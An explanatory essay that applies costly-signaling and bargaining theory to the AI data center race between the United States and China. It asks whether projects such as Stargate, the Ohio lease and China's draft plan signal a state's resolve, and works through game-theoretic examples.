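# Do AI data centers tell rivals that a state will not slow down? Sunk investment as a costly signal of resolve

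## What makes a signal costly, and which costs a data center carries

AI data centers are buildings full of specialised chips on which developers train and run artificial intelligence systems. Companies and governments around the world are building them on a scale that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, ranked in 2026 among the largest peacetime industrial mobilizations in history. Most are built because somebody wants the computing power. But much of the talk about them treats their construction as part of a race between the United States and China, and a government that watches its rival build year after year may conclude that the rival does not intend to slow down. The theory of costly signals offers a way to judge whether that conclusion is sound. Economists developed the theory in the 1970s for labor and product markets, and political scientists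 later applied it to threats between states.

### Why words prove little

Suppose a government announces that it will keep developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, at full speed. *Resolve* is the willingness to do so even if its rival does the same. The government knows how much resolve it has, but the rival doesn't. Game theorists call this private knowledge a player's *type*, and two types are enough here, resolved and unresolved. An unresolved government would slow down if its rival didn't, perhaps because it is running short of money or fears the technology. But it would much prefer that the rival give up first, so it has the same reason as a resolved government to announce that it will never slow down.

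The political scientist Branislav Slantchev explains in his lecture notes *National Security Strategy* (2014) that if listeners believed everyone who claimed to be tough, weak players would make the claim too, so listeners cannot safely believe it. *Cheap talk* is a statement that costs nothing to make, so an unresolved state can make it as easily as a resolved one.

Slantchev illustrates a way out with car warranties. A buyer cannot see how good a new car is, and every manufacturer will say its cars are excellent. The maker of a good car can offer a ten-year warranty because it will seldom have to pay for repairs. The maker of a lemon would be paying constantly, so it offers two years. The types *separate*, meaning that they act differently and the buyer can tell them apart. If honoring a warranty cost nothing, both would offer ten years, the types would *pool*, and the buyer would learn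 nothing. The maker of the good car pays little to honor its warranty. Yoder (2026) generalizes this in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*: a credible signal has to be costly to a hypothetical dishonest sender, but need not be costly to the honest one.

How costly? In one of Slantchev's models a challenger gets 0 if it leaves things alone and 10 if it escalates a dispute and its opponent yields. Escalating costs a tough challenger 5 and a weak one 11. A weak challenger would end up at −1 even if the bluff worked perfectly, so it stays home, and an opponent who sees escalation knows that she is facing the tough type. Now lower the weak challenger's cost to 7. A successful bluff leaves it with 3. The opponent gets −10 if she yields, 10 if she resists a weak challenger and −15 if she resists a tough one. Writing x for her estimate that the challenger is tough, she resists only when 10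 − 25x is greater than −10, that is, when x is below 0.8. If she starts out more than 80 percent sure that the challenger is tough, she yields, both types escalate, and the escalation tells her nothing she did not already think. (At lower starting estimates the weak type bluffs some of the time.)

A cost of 7 is heavy against a prize of 10, but it still fails to separate the types. This matters for AI because enthusiasts describe the prize as close to unlimited. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that if powerful AI brought massive economic growth, sums that look very large today might come to seem trivial. The paper is about how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use such systems to threaten their survival, but the same arithmetic applies to a state that wants to look determined. A cost of a hundred billion dollars deters a bluffer only if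 the bluffer expects to win less than that.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

James Fearon brought most of this into the study of international politics. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can signal when words are not enough. They can *sink costs* by taking an action that is expensive from the outset, such as mobilizing troops, or *tie their hands* by arranging to suffer later if they do not follow through. Leaders usually tie their hands through *audience costs*, the political damage they suffer for breaking a public commitment. Fearon's definitions, as Quek quotes them in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), are narrower than everyday use. Sunk-cost signals are costly to send but "do not affect the relative value of fighting versus acquiescing in a challenge". A tied-hands signal "increases the costs of backing down if the would-be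 challenger actually challenges" and costs nothing if no challenge comes.

In an AI race, the "challenge" is the rival continuing to race, "fighting" is the state continuing to race too, and "acquiescing" is the state slowing down. The analogy is loose because an AI race has no single moment of challenge, but the logic still applies. Let *b* be what a state gains by continuing to race rather than slowing down when its rival keeps racing. It is positive for a resolved state and negative for an unresolved one. Let *m* be the signaling cost.

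- With a sunk cost, racing on yields *b* − *m* and slowing down yields −*m*. The *m* cancels, and the state races on only if *b* is above zero, exactly as it would have done without the signal.
- With tied hands, racing on yields *b* and slowing down yields −*m*. The state races on if *b* is greater than −*m*. An unresolved state with *b* = −3 that has staked 5 on a public promise will now keep going.

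So tying hands can make an unresolved state behave as if it were resolved. Sinking costs cannot change a rational state's behavior in this way, but the earlier decision to pay can reveal the state's resolve, because a state that values the thing in dispute more highly will pay more for the chance of getting it. People often say that a country has "invested too much to stop now", but in this theory they are mistaken unless some of the investment is not sunk.

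Fearon found that leaders in his model do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying their hands raises the risk of war. Leaders in the model never bluff with either kind of signal, and he called it a puzzle that real leaders sometimes seem to. Yoder explains that tying hands is attractive partly because a resolved state never backs down and so never incurs the penalty for doing so, whereas it bears a sunk cost in full. This advantage may shrink in long contests. In a passage that Yoder quotes, Fearon doubted that a leader can tie hands far into the future, since leaders and circumstances change, and thought that sunk costs might then be "the only feasible options". A race that outlasts several governments looks like that kind of contest, which is a reason to take construction seriously as a possible signal.

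### Two more kinds of cost

Quek noticed that Fearon's two categories differ in both timing (whether the sender incurs the cost now or later) and contingency (whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterward). Combining these distinctions gives four categories, of which Fearon had described only two.

| | Due whatever the state does next | Depends on whether the state follows through |
|---|---|---|
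| **Paid now** | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| **Paid later** | Installment cost | Tied hands |

An *installment cost* is a cost that the sender takes on for the future. In Quek's example of an American nuclear base on an ally's soil, building the base sinks costs and maintaining it adds installments. When Washington has only announced that it will build the base, it has sunk nothing, and the announcement counts as an installment cost. Some installments are inescapable, for instance when dismantling the base would cost more than running it. The sender can stop paying others, and a rival will discount those. Quek concludes that escapable installments may need the backing of a tied-hands arrangement, which penalizes the sender for stopping.

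A *reducible cost* is one that the sender pays now and earns back only by following through. The standard example is civilian bomb shelters, which are a waste in peacetime but make a war less costly to the state that built them. The supplement to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* writes δ for the share of the outlay that comes back. In the notation above, racing on then yields *b* − *m* + δ*m* and slowing down yields −*m*, so the state races on if *b* + δ*m* is above zero. If δ is zero, the cost is purely sunk. If δ is 1, the state recovers its whole outlay by following through and loses all of it by backing down. Reducible costs thus share a feature with each of Fearon's categories, since a bluffer has to pay them up front and they also change its later incentives. In Quek's survey experiments, they were the only kind that raised credibility even when the cost was low.

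Authors differ on which costs count as sunk. Yoder's example of a sunk cost is money spent on fortifying a disputed asset, and he says that such spending *facilitates* a later action. In Quek's scheme, much of this spending would be reducible, because fortifications are useful if somebody attacks. A data center is more like a fortification than like burned money.

### Sorting the bill

The launch of Stargate, the best-known American project, mixed several kinds of cost. In January 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and foreign investors presented the $100 billion effort at the White House, where Oracle's Larry Ellison said his company had already begun building data centers in Texas for it, according to Defense One's *Industry launches $100B AI-infrastructure effort to keep ahead of China* (2025). According to *Stargate vs DeepSeek*, by the investment firm EQT, the project's only firm commitment at the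 time was a site in Abilene, Texas, that was already under construction for Oracle.

The bulk of the headline sum was therefore an installment cost, and most of it was escapable. A sponsor that privately means to stop after the first year pays only for that year. In the notation above, money that the sponsor saves by stopping is part of the cost of racing on, so if anything it makes stopping more attractive. Contracts can change this. A cancellation fee is a small tied-hands cost, since the buyer owes it only if it quits, and an electricity contract that the buyer must pay whether or not the site runs turns an escapable installment into an inescapable one. To judge a multi-year pledge, a rival would want to read the termination clauses, but it usually cannot.

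A president's public promise that the country will not slow down is a tied-hands signal, so its weight depends on whether anybody would punish him for breaking it. Yoder notes that publics are generally readier to punish leaders for making concessions than for showing strength, which gives a promise to race more weight than a promise of restraint. The signal also depends on what was promised. EQT reports that the Trump administration has given Stargate its blessing and promised support on regulation and permits. A leader who helps with permits and later negotiates a slowdown with Beijing has arguably broken no promise.

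Most of the money already spent on a data center is not a sunk cost, because the state can earn it back. Suppose a data center costs a state $10 billion. Ordinary customers, such as hospitals and banks, would pay back $6 billion of that over the site's life whether the state races or slows down. The state recovers another $2 billion only if it keeps training frontier systems, and it never recovers the last $2 billion. An unresolved state that builds the site as a bluff and then slows down therefore loses $4 billion, while a resolved state that keeps racing loses $2 billion. The $6 billion is hardly a cost at all, so a rival would be wrong to count it as evidence of resolve. Only the $2 billion that depends on racing gives the owner a new reason to continue.

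For real projects, these shares are hard to know, and they change over time. Data & Society (2026), a research institute, points out that the value of data centers depends on tenants' ability to bring in revenue, and that lenders have secured loans on chips whose leasing and resale value fluctuates. In a boom the owner can recover nearly all of the outlay, but in a slump much of it turns out to be sunk. A data center is therefore a more costly signal the worse it looks as a business at the time of the decision to build. An investor who expected a profit and made a loss has shown bad judgment rather than resolve. Continuing to build after the market has turned would be much better evidence of resolve.

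All of this assumes that whoever pays is also the one whose resolve is in doubt. That clearly holds when a state mobilizes troops, but not when a private company builds a data center. Fearon's and Quek's models do not treat the firm that pays and the government that decides as separate actors.

### Noticing, believing and responding

Scholars began to apply these ideas to AI only recently. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) examined how AI companies could show one another that they are behaving well. The same year, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied all four costs to AI in *Decoding Intentions*. Its examples of sunk costs include large investments in facilities for testing AI systems. It treats data centers as places to monitor, where tools that account for the chips would impose installment costs. CSET defines a costly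 signal as a statement or action for which the sender suffers a loss if it backs down, which describes only tied hands and not the other three costs the brief lists. Patell and Guest use the same four categories for restraint. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether data centers signal resolve, and claims that they do are so far inferences from a theory built around armies and crises.

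Those claims also tend to run together three questions that can have different answers.

A data center is hard to hide, but a rival that sees one may not take it as a message. *Beneficence Signaling* makes "uptake" a condition of any effective signal, meaning that the audience has to understand it as intended. A rival may also see a message where none was intended. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that not all signals are intentional, and Patell and Guest cite research in which Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private firm's laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

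How much a data center should convince a rival of a state's resolve depends on how often an unresolved state would have built it too. The amount spent matters only insofar as it affects how often resolved and unresolved states would build. Suppose a rival starts at even odds, and resolved states would build on a given scale nine times in ten. If unresolved states would do so six times in ten, seeing the construction should raise the rival's estimate of resolve from 50 to 60 percent. If they would do so only one time in ten, the estimate should rise to 90 percent.

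A rival that is convinced of a state's resolve may still not back down. In Slantchev's model, an opponent who is certain that she faces a tough challenger yields because she loses 10 by yielding and 15 by fighting. If she lost 20 by yielding, she would fight, even though she would be just as certain that the challenger was tough. Similarly, a government that thinks second place in AI would be a disaster could be entirely convinced of its rival's resolve and respond by building more.

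Answers to these questions differ among four views of the buildout. The first is that the spending proves resolve, because a state that expected to slow down would not have spent so much. The second is that the announcements are largely bluff, because sponsors can abandon the headline totals with little loss. The third is that commercial building is weak evidence about the state either way, because private capital, in the words of ORF America's *Who Builds, Wins*, flows "according to its own logic", which often does not match strategic interests. The fourth is that rivals respond by building faster themselves, whatever they believe about the state's resolve.

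## The buildouts: what was announced and who pays

The source of a project's money partly determines which of these views fits it. Private money funds the largest American projects, which the government has endorsed and helped with some land and quick permits. The largest Chinese plan would rely mainly on public money, but it was still a draft when the press reported it in June 2026.

### Stargate

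Stargate launched at the White House on January 21, 2025. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), published the same day, described a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, and would begin deploying $100 billion immediately. The initial equity funders were OpenAI, the software and cloud company Oracle, the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, and MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations.

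The federal government provided no funding. Fortune (2025) reported that President Trump promised support, including executive orders to ensure the new data centers would have enough energy. Any state money in the original equity came from Abu Dhabi.

The site in Abilene, Texas, is poor evidence of the Trump administration's resolve because the project began before Trump returned to office. It was already under construction when Stargate launched. According to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, the developer, Crusoe, applied for a permit to build a 360-megawatt power plant there five months before the launch. Texas approved the permit in six days, and Crusoe ordered its first ten turbines in December 2024.

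In September 2025 the partners added five sites in Texas, New Mexico, Ohio and elsewhere in the Midwest. OpenAI (2025) put the total, including Abilene and some projects with the cloud company CoreWeave, at nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. (One gigawatt can power roughly 750,000 American homes.) The largest part was an agreement with Oracle for up to 4.5 gigawatts, worth more than $300 billion over five years.

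Under this arrangement, Oracle spends first and OpenAI pays it back. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks data centers through satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Its *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* lists Oracle as the owner of the chips at the New Mexico site, which is still under construction, and OpenAI as their user. The $300 billion is thus largely OpenAI's promise to pay for computing, and Oracle will need much of it to cover chips and construction. Adding Oracle's spending to that promise counts the same data centers twice.

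OpenAI has also changed how it measures the project. The January 2025 announcement gave a sum of money but no figure for capacity. By September the company was writing of a "$500 billion, 10-gigawatt commitment". In *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in April, OpenAI announced that it had already passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029. "Securing" capacity here means signing contracts for it, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reported that the company had signed for 10 gigawatts. By comparison, Abilene could draw about 824 megawatts for its computers in November 2026. Bloomberg also reported that Stargate had turned from a venture among three companies into a catchall brand for all of OpenAI's data center plans. How much of the $500 billion the partners have spent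 is not publicly known.

OpenAI has also used the Stargate name for projects abroad, including ones in the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and Norway. By the end of April 2026 it had paused the British project because of energy costs and dropped the Norwegian one, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*.

### Federal land in Ohio

Washington has given more than its name to a campus in Pike County, Ohio, where the government once enriched uranium. In March 2026 the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) presented a plan for 10 gigawatts of new power generation and a data center development to match. In August OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity there. Many parties share the bill:

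- **Land.** The government leases out federal land at the site, and the developer has added private land. The developer is SB Energy, a SoftBank company, which has also agreed to pay for a faster cleanup of the old plant, according to the Department of Energy (2026).
- **Power.** Japan is to provide $33.3 billion for 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation, as part of the $550 billion that it promised to invest in the United States under a trade agreement. SB Energy is to pay for $4.2 billion of transmission lines.
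- **Buildings.** SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center. The chipmaker Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and providing credit support for the land, power and building shells of the first 4.25 gigawatts.
- **Rent.** OpenAI (2026) will start paying only as finished capacity becomes available, out of its revenue and money raised from investors.

The first 800 megawatts should be ready in 2028, and construction is to run through 2032. OpenAI has not published a total cost. Nelson's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development in Pike County* cites a *New York Times* figure of up to $500 billion, as much as was planned for all of Stargate at its launch.

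The American government's contribution is small beside these sums. It supplies land that it already owned, and the cleanup clause may save it money. The largest sum in the plan that comes through a government is Japan's, and the department did not say how much of it is public money. The risk of failure falls mainly on companies. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Nvidia will cover up to $105 billion of SB Energy's losses if OpenAI drops the lease, no other tenant is found and SB Energy has to sell the site. If the American government later decided to slow AI development, Nvidia might face a very large bill, but the Treasury would not.

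The Energy Department also says the project will pay for the new power plants and lines whether or not it uses the power. Once signed, this commitment would be an inescapable installment cost, though a company would again bear it. OpenAI notes that development still depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing.

### China's plans

Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the National Development and Reform Commission (China's main economic planning agency) and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about $295 billion over five years on a network of data centers. State-owned firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of them, and domestic suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80 percent of the technology, including the chips. The planners want to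 connect China's scattered data centers into one network by 2028.

Most of the money would come from sovereign debt, including special government bonds that typically run for more than ten years, and from state funds for strategic industries. Bank loans and private capital would supply the rest. Government borrowing on this scale to build data centers resembles the spending on armies and fortifications in signaling theory much more closely than speeding up a permit for Crusoe does.

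But the talks were at an early stage, and Bloomberg's sources warned that details could change. The planning commission and the finance ministry did not respond to requests for comment. The five-year plan that runs through 2030 includes the idea of a nationwide computing network and a pledge to prioritize data infrastructure, so Beijing had publicly committed itself to the direction, but not to the sum. In the theory's terms, the $295 billion was not yet even an installment cost, because nobody had officially promised to pay it.

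People often cite two other Chinese figures alongside this one. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several companies were building a cluster of data centers, worth about $37 billion, on one site in the city of Wuhu. The other figure is for China's national chip fund, which finances chip plants and their suppliers rather than data centers. The finance ministry, state banks and other state investors set up the fund's third phase in May 2024 with registered capital of 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. Registered capital is what shareholders have promised to contribute, so it too is a poor measure of what the fund has spent.

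Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data center already operating in Inner Mongolia, with a capital cost of about $6.4 billion. Epoch expects the site to roughly double in power and cost by early 2028. The chips belong to Huawei, which Beijing has long supported as a national champion.

### What the large American firms spend

Most American data center construction happens outside any project tied to a president. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together expect capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026). Capital spending goes on long-lived assets, which for these firms now means mainly chips and data centers. They had spent more than $515 billion of that total by the end of September, including over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. In January they had forecast a combined total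 of a little over $640 billion for the year.

This spending has begun to exceed the cash that the businesses bring in. Of the four companies, only Microsoft had money left after its investments in the third quarter, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of *Financial Times* reporting. Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion. Shareholders have started to object. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent in a day after its October results, and Amazon's fell about 7 percent after it confirmed that it would spend about $220 billion this year (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

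The Chinese plan looks modest by comparison. It averages $59 billion a year, while the four American firms spent about $70 billion a month in the third quarter. Finance.ua also reports that Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centers in Tennessee, plans to spend $278 billion on them in 2027, nearly as much as the Chinese draft allots over five years.

| | Announced | Contracted | Spent or operating | Public money |
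|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stargate (US)** | $500 billion over four years | 10 GW under OpenAI's brand; Oracle agreement above $300 billion | Abilene at about 824 MW; total spending unknown | No federal money among original funders; Abu Dhabi's share unknown |
| **Pike County, Ohio** | About 8 GW by 2032; press estimate of up to $500 billion | 20-year lease | No capacity before 2028; spending unknown | Federal land; public share of Japan's $33.3 billion unknown |
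| **China's five-year plan** | About $295 billion, in draft | Unknown | Unknown | Most of it; exact share unknown |
| **Wuhu cluster** | About $37 billion | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| **China's chip fund, third phase** | About $47 billion | Unknown | Unknown | Most of it; exact share unknown |
| **Four large US firms, 2026** | $720–740 billion | Unknown | Over $515 billion by end of September | Firms' own funds and borrowing; value of tax breaks unknown |

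The table has the most gaps in the columns for contracts and spending, which are the ones a rival would most want to see. Finished buildings are easier to check because they show up in satellite images.

### What is running

American companies own all of the largest data centers in operation. The table below uses Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest sites by power and adds Horinger for comparison. Power means what the computers can draw, excluding cooling. Epoch measures computing capacity as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip first sold in 2022.

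| Site | Chip owner or operator | Power (MW) | Computing (thousand H100s) | H100s per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475 | 1,184 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | 818 | 789 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | 1,019 | 1,237 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770 | 1,139 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769 | 1,209 |
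| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81 | 476 |

These figures are approximate and change quickly. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, behind New Carlisle. Epoch estimates that about 80 percent of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The list has 99 sites, mostly American, with a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts. Epoch estimates that it covers about 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, so it could be missing a large Chinese site.

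The lease in Ohio is for more than three times the capacity of the largest planned site that Epoch tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which is planned to reach about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028. Epoch counts a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion.

### Why the sums do not compare

China's $295 billion over five years and the United States' $730 billion a year cover different things, so they don't show that the United States is spending about twelve times as much. The Chinese figure leaves out private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, while the American one consists entirely of spending by private firms. Bloomberg also reports that China plans to build up its power grid as part of the same project, which could bring the total to at least $735 billion over five years. The American figure leaves out much of the power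 supply, since utilities and developers such as SB Energy also pay for plants and lines.

Prices also differ. Chinese data centers generally cost less because labor, components and construction are cheaper and local governments offer incentives. But a dollar probably buys less computing in China, at least with domestic chips. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for some years when they can get them, and to pay a cost penalty when they train on Chinese ones. As a rough measure of the hardware gap, a megawatt at Abilene supports about 2.6 times as much computing as a megawatt at Horinger, based on the tables. On Epoch's projections for 2028, the new site in New Mexico would support about seven times as much computing per megawatt as Horinger, because its chips will be newer. A government that reserves 80 percent of a plan's technology for domestic suppliers knowingly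 accepts this penalty, which makes the plan costlier than the headline sum suggests. However, it might do so to escape American export controls rather than to impress Washington.

"Public money" also means different things in the two countries. The Chinese state owns China Mobile and China Telecom, but both have paying customers, and a telephone company would have made some of their investments anyway. In the United States, no total includes the value of federal leases and quick permits. A rival would need to know how much each state adds to what would have happened without it, and neither country publishes that figure.

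Some of the announcements count the same money. The $33.3 billion for Ohio's gas plants is part of both Japan's trade pledge and the Energy Department's partnership, and the department acknowledged that it had announced parts of the partnership before. Contracts with Amazon account for 2 of OpenAI's 10 gigawatts, so whatever Amazon spends this year to supply them is also part of its own $220 billion. An analyst in Beijing who added up the American press releases would get a total well above what anybody plans to spend.

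## The view that sunk investment proves resolve

The claim that the buildout proves a state's resolve can rest on either of two arguments. One is that only a state already determined to race would spend so much, so the spending reveals its resolve. The other is that having so much computing capacity gives a state a new reason to keep racing, so the spending creates resolve. A project can support one of these arguments while undermining the other.

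### Chicken

The argument that building creates resolve goes back to the American economist Thomas Schelling. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) asked who backs up when two dynamite trucks meet on a road wide enough for one. Each driver would rather back up than crash, but would much prefer that the other driver backed up. Game theorists call this kind of contest *chicken*. The table shows an AI race with the same structure. Each cell lists the state's payoff first and the rival's second.

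| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State slows** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **State races** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

The state would do better to race if it knew that its rival would slow down (4 instead of 3), and to slow down if it knew that its rival would race (2 instead of 1). The rival faces the same choice, so each waits for the other to give way. But if the state makes itself unable to stop, and the rival can see this, the rival gets 2 by slowing down and 1 by racing. It therefore slows down, and the state gets 4, its best result. In Schelling's words, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

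Neither state in this game starts with any resolve. Against a rival that keeps racing, racing on yields 1 and slowing down yields 2, so *b*, the gain from racing on, is −1 for both. Both states know this, so spending reveals nothing new. A sunk cost would not create resolve either, since it leaves *b* unchanged. For that, a state needs something that makes slowing down impossible, or worse than racing.

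Schelling's example is a man who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows this and won't believe that $16,000 is his limit. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Going over the limit would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet works only if the buyer cannot cancel it and the seller knows about it. A data center only partly meets the second condition. A rival can see the building, but the equivalent of the bet is whatever makes stopping expensive, and much of that is in private contracts.

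Schelling also noticed a further weakness of contracts, which is that people can renegotiate transfers. The seller could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet, since the $5,000 would only pass from one person to another. If OpenAI broke its agreement with Oracle, any compensation it paid would go to Oracle, so the United States as a whole would lose much less than OpenAI did. A government that wanted to slow down could try to settle the matter among the companies, but it could not negotiate away a real loss, such as the money spent on a building with no other use.

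### When a government cannot stop its own companies

The analogy with a state that binds itself may hold even when the data centers are privately owned, since Schelling argued that weakness is often an advantage in bargaining. An American negotiator whose position Congress has fixed by law can hold out for it, because everybody at the table knows he has no authority to concede. Union officials do something similar when they stir up their members before wage talks and then tell management that they could not settle for less even if they wanted to.

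By the same reasoning, a president could tell Beijing that he cannot offer a slowdown, because he has encouraged companies to spend hundreds of billions of dollars and has no quick legal means of making them stop. This may be the best reply to the objection that American data centers belong to companies. It depends on Beijing believing that the president is powerless, which may be hard for officials used to directing their own firms. The Chinese government could hardly make the same claim about data centers run by its state-owned telephone companies.

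The advantage disappears if both sides bind themselves. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter. An offer binds its author once it is signed, but the other person learns of it only when the letter arrives, so both may have signed before either letter is delivered. In the table, if both states bind themselves to race, they get 1 each. Large computing projects carry a similar risk because their sponsors commit years before the results are visible. OpenAI signed its Ohio lease in 2026 for capacity that will start to arrive in 2028. If such contracts do bind a country, two rivals could both be bound before either has seen the other's finished buildings.

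### How much spending would reveal resolve

Unlike the players in a game of chicken, a real government does not know exactly what its rival wants, so a state's spending can give its rival information about its resolve. Suppose a rival's slowdown is worth 100 to a resolved state and 60 to an unresolved one. The rival will slow down if it becomes convinced that the state is resolved. If the state builds nothing, the rival assumes it is unresolved and keeps racing. A resolved state then races too and gets 20, while an unresolved state slows down and gets 0.

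Let *m* be the cost, after subtracting any income from customers, of a data center that convinces the rival. This cost is the same for both types.

- A resolved state gets 100 − *m* by building and 20 by not building. It builds if *m* is no more than 80.
- An unresolved state gets 60 − *m* by building and 0 by not building. It stays out if *m* is at least 60.

Only spending between 60 and 80 separates the types. The next table compares three possible costs.

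| Cost of building | Resolved state's payoff if it builds and the rival slows (20 if it doesn't build) | Unresolved state's payoff if it builds and the rival slows (0 if it doesn't build) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 10 | The unresolved state has reason to copy the resolved one |
| 70 | 30 | −10 | Only the resolved state builds |
| 90 | 10 | −30 | Neither builds |

At 70, the rival can safely conclude that a state that builds is resolved. Unlike the carmakers in the warranty example, both types of state pay the same price, but they differ in how much they want the rival to slow down.

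A resolved state will spend at most what it gains from the signal, which is 100 − 20 = 80. If it expected to get 50 rather than 20 from a race against a determined rival, it would spend at most 50. An unresolved state would spend up to 60, so no level of spending would distinguish the two. A state that is confident of winning anyway has little reason to spend money on scaring off its rival, so a rival that sees modest spending cannot be sure that the state lacks resolve.

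Spending more than the minimum needed to prove resolve proves nothing extra. If a state spends 75 when 60 would have been enough, the other 15 adds nothing to the signal. This is a reason not to treat every increase in construction as stronger proof. When the largest American companies build more, it is most likely because they want the computers.

The values for the United States and China are unknown. The view is most convincing for spending that is very large, brings in little other income and would make no sense for a government that expected to slow down soon. Of the projects announced so far, China's debt-funded draft plan would come closest to this if Beijing adopted it, though Beijing might value the data centers for reasons unrelated to a race.

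### Who is supposed to be convinced

Some commentators describe the buildout as a display of determination. Richard Whittle, an economist at Salford Business School in England, told the investment firm EQT that Stargate was "a big signal to the market that we're prepared to do whatever it takes". That signal is aimed at investors, who want to know whether money will keep flowing into American AI. Beijing would want to know whether Washington would ever tell the companies to slow down, and a firm commitment to investors may not answer that.

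Tom Vazdar, a professor at the Open Institute of Technology, came closer to talking about rivals. He told EQT that Stargate's scale "is driving an AI arms race" and that American firms would dominate AI computing if others did not keep up. But he was also speaking to an investment firm's readers, and he described pressure on others to match the project, whereas the rival in the signalling example is supposed to give way. EQT notes that President Emmanuel Macron presented €109 billion of AI investment as "France's Stargate" in February 2025, a few weeks after the American launch. France is an ally of the United States, but Macron evidently wanted a similar project.

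A statement to one audience can still affect another. Schelling's union officials speak to their members, and the speeches work because management is also listening. If American voters came to see a slowdown as a national humiliation, speeches meant for them would make it hard for a president to slow down, and Beijing could see that. A promise to investors constrains a president less, because shareholders can punish a chief executive who abandons a project, but the president does not answer to them.

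Outside observers also find it hard to tell whether anyone means to send a signal. Schelling warned that an observer can seldom be sure whether a visible tactic is calculated, intuitive or accidental. Intention hardly matters to the argument that building creates resolve, as long as the state's incentives change.

### Capacity that changes what its owner wants

Suppose that, for the unresolved state in the signalling example, racing on against a determined rival is worth −30 and slowing down is worth 0. The state now builds a data center that returns 50, but only while it keeps racing. Racing on is then worth −30 + 50 = 20, so the state races, whatever it paid for the data center. This makes it as willing to race as the resolved state was before building anything.

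The same return can stop the data center from showing which type of state built it. Suppose the data center costs 70, which separated the types before, and the state keeps racing after its rival slows down, as the lone racer does in chicken. The unresolved state now gets 60 − 70 + 50 = 40 by building and 0 by staying out, so both types build and the rival cannot tell which it is facing. The rival may not need to know, because either type will race once it has built. To separate the types again, the data center would have to cost between 110 and 130, which is the old range plus the return of 50.

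The two arguments therefore conflict. The more a data center earns for a state that keeps racing, the stronger that state's reason to continue, but the less its decision to build reveals about what it wanted beforehand. Construction proves a state's original determination only if the costs are not recovered, whereas the argument that construction has locked the state in requires returns that depend on racing.

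Economists worked out the second case for companies. In *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, Dixit (1979; journal version 1980) examined how an established firm can use investment to influence a potential competitor's expectations about entering the market. The established firm first chooses how much production capacity to build. The competitor sees this and decides whether to enter. If it enters, both firms choose how much to produce.

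An invented example shows why the order matters. Suppose the price of a product is 100 minus the total number of units sold. Each unit costs 10 for labor and materials and another 30 for the capacity to make it. If neither firm has built anything yet, each firm pays 40 per unit and makes 20 units. The price is 60, and the entrant earns 20 × 20 = 400. Now suppose the established firm has already paid for 40 units of capacity. Each of those units now costs it only 10 to make, and its best plan is to make all 40 even if the entrant comes in. The entrant's best reply is to make 10 units. The price falls to 50, and the entrant earns 10 × 10 = 100. If setting up costs 120, the entrant stays out.

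The capacity works as a threat because the established firm would want to use it. In an earlier model by the economist Michael Spence, firms kept idle capacity to deter competitors. According to *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, a set of lecture notes from AUEB, a university in Athens, Dixit showed that this result relied on a threat the firm would not have wanted to carry out, so the equilibrium was not "subgame-perfect". Similarly, a rival should care less about how many data centers a state owns than about whether the state would want to run them at full speed if the rival kept racing.

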